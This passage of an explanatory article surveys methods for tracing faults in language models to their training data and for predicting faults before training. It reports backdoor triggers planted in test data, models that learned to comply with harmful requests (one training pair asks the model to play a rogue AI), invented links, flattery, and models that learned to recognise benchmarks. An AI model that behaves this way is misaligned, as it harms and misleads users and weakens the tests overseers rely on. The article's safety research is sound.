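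Their solution is to measure influence on a feature instead of on the reply's wording. Let $v$ be the feature's direction, $x$ a prompt and reply that show the fault, and $a(x)$ the model's activations on them at one layer. The feature's activation, $v \cdot a(x)$, becomes the behaviour measure in the influence function. The score of a training example $z$ is then

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

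The minus sign makes the score positive for examples that strengthened the feature. For the revenge reply, the score identified groups of training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the harmful part of the data.

The new score takes as much computation as the old one, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it in four steps:

1. They leave out the inverse Hessian, as if the weights could move equally easily in every direction. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z$. Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to its activations. The tables $J_x$ and $J_z$ record how the activations on the bad reply and on the training example change with each weight.
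2. They replace $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix. This assumes that training on the example moves the activations on the bad reply in exactly the direction that would lower the example's own loss. The score is now $-v \cdot g_z$.
3. They replace $-g_z$, which points towards activations that fit the training reply better, with a difference between two sets of activations. If $p$ is the training prompt, $r$ the training reply and $r'$ the reply the model would write itself, the score is $v \cdot [a(p, r) - a(p, r')]$.
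4. They drop the model's own reply, which leaves the dot product $v \cdot a(p, r)$.

The third formula, the **projection difference**, comes from a 2025 paper on **persona vectors**, which are directions in activation space that seem to control character traits such as malice. That paper used the formula to find fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Kowal and colleagues call the last formula the **vector filter**.

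The derivation shows how the formulas are related, but it doesn't guarantee that the shorter ones are accurate. After the second step, the calculation no longer includes the bad reply, so the score depends only on the feature. The third step is also more of an argument about direction than exact algebra, because the size of the gradient depends on how badly the model predicts the training reply, which the difference in activations measures only roughly.

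Accounting for the model's own reply can change which training replies rank highest. Suppose an engineer is tracing a feature for flattery. One training reply compliments a user's poem and has a feature activation of 3.0, but the model's own reply would already reach 2.9. Another praises a dangerous plan and has an activation of 2.0, while the model's own reply would have 0. The vector filter ranks the poem reply first. The projection difference subtracts the activation of the model's own reply, so the poem reply scores 0.1 and the dangerous-plan reply scores 2.0. This ranking is more sensible because the model has little to learn from a reply it would nearly have written anyway.

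### Removing the data behind a feature

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on four fine-tuning sets, one each for bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme political opinions and faulty arithmetic. Half of the examples in each set were harmful or wrong, and the rest were ordinary. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each set, ranked the examples, removed some of them and trained the models again. A judge model scored the new models from 0 to 100 for malice and for sycophancy.

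Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait scores, and training only on those examples raised them. In the most striking case, training Qwen on the full set of insecure code gave a malice score of only about 1, but training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high. The examples labeled harmful were evidently not all equally harmful, so retraining is a better test of a method than counting how many of them it finds.

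Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. The simpler methods were less consistent. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference gave the best results on medical advice and political opinions. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what it would have written anyway. But when they traced malice to faulty arithmetic, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A reply that doubles a number when it should halve it doesn't look malicious, even if training on many such replies affects the model's character.

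The simpler methods are much faster:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 13.5 days with Concept Influence and 16 hours with the vector filter. The times for the first two methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because the model has to write its own reply to every training prompt.

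The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees in which 2–3% of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter, the fastest method, rated safest gave the same 67 with a malice score of 0.8. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since a random 5% would also contain far fewer toxic conversations.

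### Tracing one attention head

An engineer may know which component is involved in an error without having a direction for it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, showed in January how to trace a single attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. They choose a number $f$ that measures how well the head does its job, then calculate influence using only the head's own weights, $\theta_h$:

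$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top H_h^{-1} \, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

Chen and colleagues mainly studied **induction heads**, which help a model continue repeated patterns. If the name "Nina Okafor" appears early in a text and "Nina" comes up again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. These heads form during a fairly short period of pretraining, so they scored all the training data from that period.

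The highest-scoring text was extremely repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". A person looking for text that teaches a model to learn from its context would probably not have chosen these examples. The top tenth of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence, and examples that influenced one induction head tended to influence others.

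The researchers then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the same random seeds and data order. They removed or repeated high-scoring examples, which made up at most 10% of the data. Removal delayed or suppressed the heads, and repetition made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

By the end of training, however, the heads reached similar levels whether or not the researchers had changed the data. In another test, Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the training examples, and the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that the selected examples mostly affect how fast the heads form, and that the ability comes from the data as a whole.

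Deleting the most influential training examples to fix an error may only delay it if the error depends on a mechanism that is useful for many other tasks. An engineer who retrains only briefly to save money could easily conclude that the error is fixed. A mechanism that helps with only a few examples may be easier to prevent, but the experiments with induction heads don't test this.

The same changes to the data also strengthened or weakened in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support that ability. The evidence is suggestive, but repetitive text could also have improved other components. To confirm the link, an experimenter would also need to ablate the heads in the retrained models.

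Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the top examples because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute.

### Matching examples without naming a feature

Researchers can also compare whole activations, which avoids having to choose a feature. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) proposed representation-gradient tracing, which gives each example a signature made of two lists of numbers. One list is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the reply, which shows how the activation would have to change to produce that reply. The method then ranks training examples by how similar their signatures are to that of the bad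 reply.

The choice of layer matters, so the method compares each layer's activations with those of the previous layer and picks the point where they are least similar. If similarity has no clear minimum, it uses the last layer.

Li and colleagues mixed small sets of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, 98 to 100 of the 100 examples that the new method ranked highest were harmful, compared with 43 to 56 for the best of six older methods. The new method was also almost perfect in a test with backdoors, where a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave. In that test, no other method averaged more than about 10 correct examples in its top 100.

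These scores measure whether a method finds the planted examples, which can be easy to recognise. If a backdoor trigger appears in both the test prompt and the planted data, their activations will be similar whether or not those examples taught the model anything. A harder test would be to separate the examples that taught the bad behaviour from those that merely contain the trigger. The signature also uses only the first token of the reply, which suits refusals or replies that begin in Russian, but may contain little information about a false link 300 tokens into an answer.

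Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (April 2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Without that instruction, the model refused both before and after preference training. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, notes that training that improves a model overall can weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

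Goodfire's method compares differences on both sides. For each of 150 harmful prompts, the researchers took the reply from after preference training and the reply from before it. They ran both through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the earlier reply's average from the later one's. The mean of these differences is the behaviour vector, $b$. For each training pair, with prompt $p$, they subtracted the activations on the rejected reply from those on the accepted one, and scored the pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

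$$\text{score} = \cos\big(b,\; a(p, r_{\text{accepted}}) - a(p, r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is similar to the projection difference, but uses the rejected reply instead of the model's own. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, and repeated the preference training. On 120 prompts from real conversations, the rate of harmful replies fell by 63%, and results on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal did not worsen. A gradient-based method and a judge model achieved smaller reductions, although both did better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about \$30 once the researchers had built the behaviour vector, compared with \$320 for the gradient method and \$500 for the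 judge.

Two other repairs worked better. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top pairs reduced harmful replies by 78%, with a small drop in mathematics performance. Removing all data from the worst four of the 20 models that had written the training replies reduced harmful replies by 84%. But these larger reductions don't identify the cause more precisely. Swapping the labels teaches the model to refuse, so it could help even if the original pairs had contributed nothing to the fault. Removing the pairs tests more cleanly whether they caused it.

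Among these studies, Goodfire's provides the strongest evidence for a complete explanation of a naturally occurring fault. The researchers also added the behaviour vector to the earlier model's activations, which made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the prompt contained an instruction about format, the same odd condition under which the fault appeared. They therefore tested both links by intervening.

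### Tracing a decision that uses many features

A decision such as whether to refuse a request may depend on many features at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore build a simple model of the decision and trace how training changes it. For Llama 3.2 3B, they chose 75 sparse autoencoder features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a weighted sum of these features to the log-probability of "I can't". With the features in a table $X$ and the log-probabilities in a list $Y$, the weights are

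$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming too large.

The researchers then simulated one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and calculated how $W$ would shift. Training on an example can change the features' response to a prompt, which alters $X$, or change how likely the model is to refuse, which alters $Y$. Because $W$ has an exact formula, they can estimate each contribution separately.

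This can reveal side effects. One training example taught the model to refuse the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". As expected, it pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal. But it also pushed a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for questions about copyright towards compliance. An investigator who looked only at whether the model became more likely to refuse would miss these changes.

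The weighted sum, however, predicts the model's refusals poorly. For 64–70% of new prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse. On the broadest test it scored 69.6%, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 68.0%. Its largest positive weight belonged to a feature that was less active on prompts the model refused. Habibi and colleagues think this weight served to offset the other features. Reading the weights as the reasons for a refusal would therefore be a mistake.

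They also removed examples that seemed to affect the wrong features and trained the model again. Removing examples by a fixed rule raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.0%. When people reviewed the flagged examples and decided which to remove, accuracy rose to 84.0%. The test used only 200 prompts, so the larger gain is nine replies, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test removing random examples for comparison. The original model had scored 85.0%, but it refused only 74% of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned models refused 96–97%. The method may be useful for choosing which examples a person should check, but the researchers haven't shown that those examples caused the errors.

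### What if the feature is wrong?

All these methods depend on how the investigator represents the error. Suppose the engineer tracing false links chooses a feature for scholarly citations. Ablating that feature, or removing the citation-heavy replies that the method finds in the training data, may reduce false links only because the model writes fewer links of any kind. Both steps of the explanation would appear to pass their tests, even though the engineer had traced the wrong behavior.

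The ranking of training examples depends on the formula as well as the feature. Suppose an engineer tries to trace Claude's language switching with a feature for Russian text. The vector filter would rank ordinary Russian conversations as highly as English prompts mispaired with Russian replies, because both contain Russian replies. The projection difference should do much better, because it compares each training reply with the answer the model would have given on its own. The difference is small for a Russian prompt, which the model would have answered in Russian anyway, but large for an English prompt with a Russian reply, because the model would have answered in English.

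But the engineer would first have to think of looking for a feature for Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they would have struggled to think of the right question in advance, and noticed the fixation only because they were reading open-ended descriptions. *Where do LLM values come from* similarly notes that a related method for predicting side effects from data requires knowing what kind of behaviour to test for. Habibi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, which uses a fixed list of 75 chosen features, can't detect influence through other features or those that first emerge during fine-tuning.

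One alternative is to search for features that training has changed. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues gave a 33-million-parameter story model a hidden trigger that made it write hateful text. They trained several crosscoders on different combinations of the model and data from before and after the change. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several layers. The researchers compared the dictionaries to find features that were new to the altered model, then used these features to rank the training data without any information about the trigger. On average, about 96% of the top ten examples contained the trigger. This is promising, but the trigger was the only thing the researchers had added, whereas a full round of training changes many features.

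Goodfire's behaviour vector reduces the problem in a different way. It comes from the model's replies, so nobody has to name a feature. But it includes every difference between the earlier and later replies, including their length. Goodfire also tried to find faults without choosing a behaviour in advance, by grouping prompts and training pairs with similar differences. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, and others contained changes in formatting or longer greetings. The company doesn't claim that this method would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

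Even a good representation of a behaviour can pick out training examples whose removal doesn't change the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven of its habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using probes, EK-FAC, a judge model and a method based on Goodfire's. For most habits, removing the top 10% reduced the habit no more than removing a random 10%. Refusal was the only habit that filtering clearly reduced. About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so a 10% cut was far more than enough to remove them all.

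The methods themselves were not useless. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, which caused emergent misalignment. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and trained the model again:

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
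| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0% |

The judge model did best using only the text, so an investigator may not need the model's internals when the harm is obvious to a reader. Filtering by activation differences reduced misalignment more than filtering by EK-FAC did, even though it removed slightly fewer of the bad examples. If the difference isn't noise between training runs, it supports the finding by Kowal and colleagues that some harmful examples matter much more than others.

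Rosser and Lee think filtering failed on most habits because the model had acquired them before fine-tuning. Training it only on coding problems also brought out the habits, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. When the researchers made the model from before fine-tuning begin its reasoning with "Okay,", most habits moved closer to their fine-tuned levels. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model act more consistently as an assistant, and the habits came with that role. The experiment used only 1% of the full dataset and a light form of fine-tuning, so a complete training run might teach more of these habits directly.

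An engineer can check for this problem before tracing anything by measuring the feature and the behaviour in a copy of the model saved before the suspected stage of training. If the feature already has the same effect in that copy, the engineer has to start the search with data used earlier in training.

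## Can faults in the data be found before or during training?

Tracing usually starts from an error in a trained model, and repairing the error often means training again. Finding the fault in the data first would avoid this, but simply reading the data is an unreliable way to find it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers predicted a dataset's side effect in 63% of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

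Preference data makes faults easier to find because each pair shows what training will reward. If the preferred replies contain more links than the rejected ones, the model will probably learn to write more links. But the replies differ in many ways, and nobody knows in advance which differences to count.

### Testing preference data before training

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, uses the model's own features to do the counting. Before preference training begins, the method runs the preferred and rejected replies through the model and tests which features separate them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the details. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the open preference dataset that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3, and analysed 259,842 pairs in five steps:

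1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on the model's activations, then grouped latents that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 feature clusters, which stand for broader concepts than single latents do.
2. They ran both replies of every pair through the model and recorded how often each latent was active.
3. They sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either reply, ignoring which reply was preferred.
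4. For each group and each feature cluster, they calculated whether the features appear more in the preferred replies or in the rejected ones.
5. They kept only the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data. A language model labelled each group, and a person could then read the pairs in it.

The third step does not use the preference labels, to avoid a circular result. If the researchers had grouped pairs by how the two replies differ, the grouping itself would have produced large differences within each group.

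For the fourth step, they count a feature as active in a reply if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. The score of pair $i$ on feature cluster $m$ is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{(\text{features active only in the preferred reply}) - (\text{features active only in the rejected reply})}{\text{features in the cluster}}$$

Suppose a cluster contains ten features for refusals. In one pair, the preferred reply activates one feature that the rejected reply doesn't, and the rejected reply activates six that the preferred reply doesn't. The pair's score is (1 - 6)/10 = -0.5. If the average score is -0.4 for pairs about violent fiction and -0.1 for all other pairs, the difference is -0.3, and training will probably make the model less likely to refuse requests for violent fiction. We need to compare with the other pairs because preferred replies may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer replies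 tend to activate more features.

A second version of the method first collects the prompts that most strongly express a concept, then tests how the preferred replies to them differ from the rejected ones. This can distinguish data that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that trains it to refuse harmless requests for advice. A count of refusals across the whole dataset would combine both kinds.

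### What the R-squared of 0.9 measures

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after this training, and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed between the two sets of replies. They compared these changes with the differences between preferred and rejected replies in the data. The R-squared of 0.9 means that the differences in the data account for about 90% of the variation in the observed changes across feature clusters.

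This result is strong, but it covers only feature changes in one model trained on one dataset, with prompts drawn from that same dataset. It doesn't mean that the method finds 90% of faults or that a given warning has a 90% chance of being right. Broad changes in style or tone could also account for much of the variation, and ordinary tests would catch those.

R-squared was only 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. Bhalla and colleagues expected this version to score lower because a group of similar prompts often makes up about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. But it found most of the surprising faults, so 0.58 is the more relevant figure for finding faults nobody has thought of.

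Goodfire's method measures how the replies differ in terms of concepts the model already represents, but how much of this difference the model will learn is still a prediction. Goodfire therefore goes too far when it argues that its method can directly measure what training will teach, whereas a language model reading the dataset has to guess.

### What Goodfire found in Dolci

The most serious fault was that preference training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even as it improved their general performance. Many of the preference pairs responsible for this used a fictional framing. In one, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and to find a drug dealer there. The preferred reply plays along, while the rejected reply refuses. Before preference training, the model refused to help with a thriller scene about illegally modifying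 a handgun, but afterwards it tried to help.

The same decline appeared in Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The training made them more compliant in general, which helps users with both ordinary and dangerous requests.

The other faults appeared only with particular kinds of prompts:

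- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links. The researchers checked some by hand and found that nearly all were false.
- **Flattery about physics.** The trained model praised users for nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics, where the earlier model had responded neutrally. Its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, so those tests would have missed the problem.
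- **Recognising tests.** The model became better at naming the benchmark that a question came from, which could make its scores on those benchmarks less reliable.
- **Odd fan fiction.** In one group of pairs, users asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The preferred replies wrote the scene in vivid detail and the rejected replies declined. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

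The fan fiction is the best argument for searching the data directly, because developers can test for harmful compliance or false links, but nobody would write a test for fan fiction. The invented links are a real counterpart to the chatbot's false links, and their likely cause is visible in the data. According to Goodfire, the model learned to produce authoritative-looking links because they made replies look helpful.

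### Planted traits and four remedies

The researchers also planted traits in the data, so that they would know which traits to expect in the trained model. One trait was mentioning goblins, a reference to the habit OpenAI had traced in its own models. The others were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding a position on contested questions. For each trait, they replaced the replies to about 5% of Dolci's prompts, or 13,680 pairs, so that the preferred reply showed the trait and the rejected one did not. They also rewrote about 5% of the replies in the supervised fine-tuning data, because preference training does not easily strengthen a trait that a model almost never shows. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated questions.

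They then repeated the preference training with four remedies, each of which reduces the model's incentive to learn the trait:

- **Filtering** removes the pairs, or just the words, that express the trait most strongly.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait, such as "Weave the word 'goblin' 3–6 times". The model can then attribute the goblins to the instruction instead of learning to mention them everywhere. Developers leave the instruction out once training is over.
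- **Steering** adds the trait's direction to the activations during training. This makes the trait likely without any change to the weights, so the model has less reason to learn it. The 2025 paper on persona vectors used a similar technique.
- **Reward shaping** calculates how strongly a reply shows the trait and subtracts this from the reward.

The last three remedies share a mathematical form. With ordinary DPO, the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The adjusted loss is

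$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta + \lambda s)$$

Here $s$ measures how far the trait alone explains the preference, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A pair's effect on training is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta - \lambda s)$. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so without a correction this factor is 0.5. If the preferred reply is full of goblins and $\lambda s = 2$, the factor falls to 0.12, and the pair has about a quarter of the effect it would have without the correction. If the rejected reply has the goblins and $\lambda s = -2$, the factor rises to 0.88, so the model learns more from that pair.

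All four remedies could reduce the planted traits substantially, but how well each worked depended on the trait. Filtering out single words was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on a few specific words.

This is better evidence for the remedies than for the search. To apply the remedies, the researchers built a direction for each trait they already knew about, using separate examples of it. Goodfire says its search also identified the goblins, but these were easy to find because the planted pairs made up about 5% of the data, roughly 50 times the share of a typical group of prompts in the search for unknown faults.

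### Faults that were only partly fixed

Among the faults that Dolci itself contained, the remedies worked best on broad habits. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce five kinds of formatting one at a time, including bold text, emojis and tables, and counted each with a simple text search. Reward shaping and word filtering worked best and usually changed general performance little, but reducing one kind of formatting often reduced the others. Detecting the formatting with sparse autoencoder features was more selective than other detection methods but removed less of it overall.

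Reward shaping was also the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without causing too many refusals of harmless ones. A stronger correction can make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before preference training, whereas filtering only stops it from learning a habit. The researchers dropped inoculation prompting from this experiment because it gave no consistent improvement. Their first attempt at steering made the model's refusal direction less effective, perhaps because the data trained the model in the opposite direction and the model learned to bypass the intervention. Steering on the rejected replies worked better.

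The narrow faults were much harder to remove. The researchers reported the best remedy they had found for each of four faults: invented links, flattery about physics, recognising tests and odd fan fiction. On average these remedies reduced the faults, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Even with that remedy, the model invented more links than it had before preference training.

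Removing the obvious examples can fail, as it did with the fan fiction. The researchers filtered these stories out of the preference data, but preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to write them. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. The model probably learned to write them from that data, and other preference pairs, perhaps those that reward fan fiction in general, then strengthened the habit.

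Bhalla and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the way the remedies treat each concept as independent of the others. Flattery about physics combines a subject with a way of responding, and the model may not represent that combination separately. If an engineer penalises flattery in general, the model may also become less polite. The researchers suggest that future methods account for how concepts are related, for example by reducing agreement with false claims while preserving politeness.

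Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for designing models, so it has a financial interest in these results. It does state plainly in its announcement that some faults remain, and others can check much of the work because the data is public.

### What open data made it possible to check

Ai2 publishes the Dolci pairs, copies of Olmo from several stages of training, the training recipes and OLMES, its set of standard tests. The researchers read individual replies to find the pairs that rewarded harmful compliance. They used the copy of the model from before preference training to check that refusals declined during that stage. They then followed the recipes to repeat the stage with one change, and used OLMES to see whether the repair damaged other abilities. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, told Ai2 that with these materials the team didn't have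 to guess which part of the process had contributed to an effect.

Because Ai2's fine-tuning and preference data are open, the researchers could also train Meta's Llama on them. Its refusals weakened too, which suggests that the fault comes from the data rather than from something peculiar to Olmo. Without the fine-tuning data, they could not have run this test or found the second source of the fan fiction.

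Even with open data, an explanation can be incomplete. Ai2 says Goodfire traced only part of the decline in refusals to particular examples. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the earlier copies of most commercial models, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its search for goblins.

### Forecasts for ordinary fine-tuning data

Goodfire's main method needs pairs of replies, but much fine-tuning data has only one reply per prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effects of such data by imitating them in an untrained copy of the model. They run the examples through the model and average the activations at each example's last token. This gives a vector $h_{\text{data}}$ for each layer. They then add the vector to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

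$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\, h_{\text{data}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's normal activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the altered model more often names pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data will do the same.

The researchers tested this on datasets that people and language models had screened to remove any visible connection to the preference they taught. Keyword searches and a language model that read the data detected nothing. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B gave the answer in question before training and after it, and what the method predicted:

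| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted an increase but greatly underestimated it, and for New York it got the direction wrong. A developer who saw only the predictions would have considered the Reagan data slightly worrying, but that data almost completely determined the model's answer.

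Even the good predictions may overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which value is best. In the Reagan test, increasing $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 often made the predicted rate collapse because the model began to write nonsense.

For Qwen3 14B, the method took about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. However, it makes a prediction for a whole dataset and can't identify the examples responsible, so it is more useful as an early warning than as a way to trace a fault. The researchers tested it on datasets made up entirely of biased examples, and they expect mixed data to be harder.

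A forecast can be made without access to the model's activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of whether fine-tuning a given model on a dataset would significantly increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy. When leading language models simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability, they scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

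A more structured system, which scored 0.80, uses an AI agent to search the dataset for harmful patterns. A language model then rates how strongly these patterns push towards the fault and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the fault arises after fine-tuning in general and how often the model being fine-tuned already shows it. The result is encouraging because the test used stronger models and different datasets from those used to fit the system.

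Better forecasts didn't always lead to better models. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples their system flagged from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment than models trained on all the data, but little better in open-ended conversations. The forecasting studies use different data and different measures, so comparing their scores can't show whether looking inside the model predicts faults better than reading the data carefully.

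### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also make later errors easier to trace by building source labels into the model during training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms. In the first, it simply learns to write the reply. In the second, a special debug token comes before the prompt, and the model learns to write the reply followed by the dataset's tag. The total loss is

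$$L = L_{\text{reply}} + \beta\, L_{\text{reply and tag}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the tagged examples count. If a developer later adds the debug token to a prompt, the model writes its reply and names a source. Without the token, users see only the reply.

The researchers trained two models on five datasets, which covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. They used supervised fine-tuning for the first four and reinforcement learning for the fifth. On questions the models hadn't seen in training, they measured how often each method named the correct dataset:

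| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 word matching | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Text embeddings | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

A separate classifier was therefore slightly more accurate, but it requires running a second model. DebugLM did better on very short replies. When the researchers turned two of the datasets into two-option questions that the model answered with a single letter, DebugLM remained accurate while the other methods largely failed. But this comparison seems unfair, because DebugLM also processes the question, whereas the other methods apparently had to identify the source from the letter alone.

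Mo and colleagues also tested replies that draw on two sources. They generated ten replies to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. DebugLM succeeded on 99.6% of questions with Llama and 99.8% with Qwen, compared with 95.8% and 94.5% for the classifier. This measure doesn't penalise wrong tags, so an answer that also lists wrong sources counts the same as one that names only the right two. In a further test, they replaced the broad tags with 199 tags for individual authors and 14 for categories of unsafe content, and DebugLM still outperformed the other methods.

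Developers can also use the tags to block a dataset. After some extra training, the model refuses questions related to a dataset when that dataset's tag is placed before the prompt. In the tests, the models refused nearly all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others. This can quickly contain a faulty dataset while engineers prepare a new model, but it also blocks the correct answers the model learned from that dataset.

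All these tests check whether the tag matches the dataset a question came from, not whether that dataset caused the reply. Suppose the model learned a false medical claim in pretraining and repeats it when a user asks a medical question. The model would probably name the medical dataset, because the question resembles the ones there, even if every example in that dataset is correct. Without counterfactual retraining, the tag is only evidence of a correlation between the dataset and the reply.

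The method also can't help with an existing model, because developers have to add the tags during training. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They warn that someone could fine-tune a model to name false sources, which would make invented claims look more credible.

### Tracing odd outputs during pretraining

Pretraining is the hardest stage to debug by experiment because a full run takes months and a company may be able to afford only one. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how the developers SII and Xinxu AI used AI agents to find faults while building a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. They first ran two pilots, stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and looked for strange replies to greetings and common questions.

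When the agents found a recurring pattern, they wrote a program to detect it and searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which matches to investigate first. The agents then followed the suspicious subsets back through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, comparing the data at each stage to find where the fault had entered. They proposed a repair, and a person had to approve it before they applied it. The account describes three cases in detail:

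| Odd output | Source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text resembling a secret key, followed by the same configuration settings again and again | Poorly cleaned configuration files in the code data | Remove this material |
| A multiple-choice question about whether a sentence makes sense, in reply to a request for dinner ideas | Synthetic questions in part of an open question-answering dataset | Filter synthetic data more strictly |
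| An endless series of nearly identical division problems | Synthetic data generated from prompts with too little variety | Vary the prompts |

These explanations are convincing because the outputs closely resemble the data the agents found, and because the agents identified the processing stage as well as the text. The cases were fairly easy, like OpenAI's goblins, because a program can search for a fixed question or a repeated block of settings.

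The team evaluated the model again after the repairs but, in describing the three cases, didn't report how often the odd outputs appeared before and after. It did report that the average score on 22 benchmarks, measured after 1 trillion tokens of training, rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Many parts of the data and training recipe changed between these runs, so the team doesn't attribute the improvement to any single repair.

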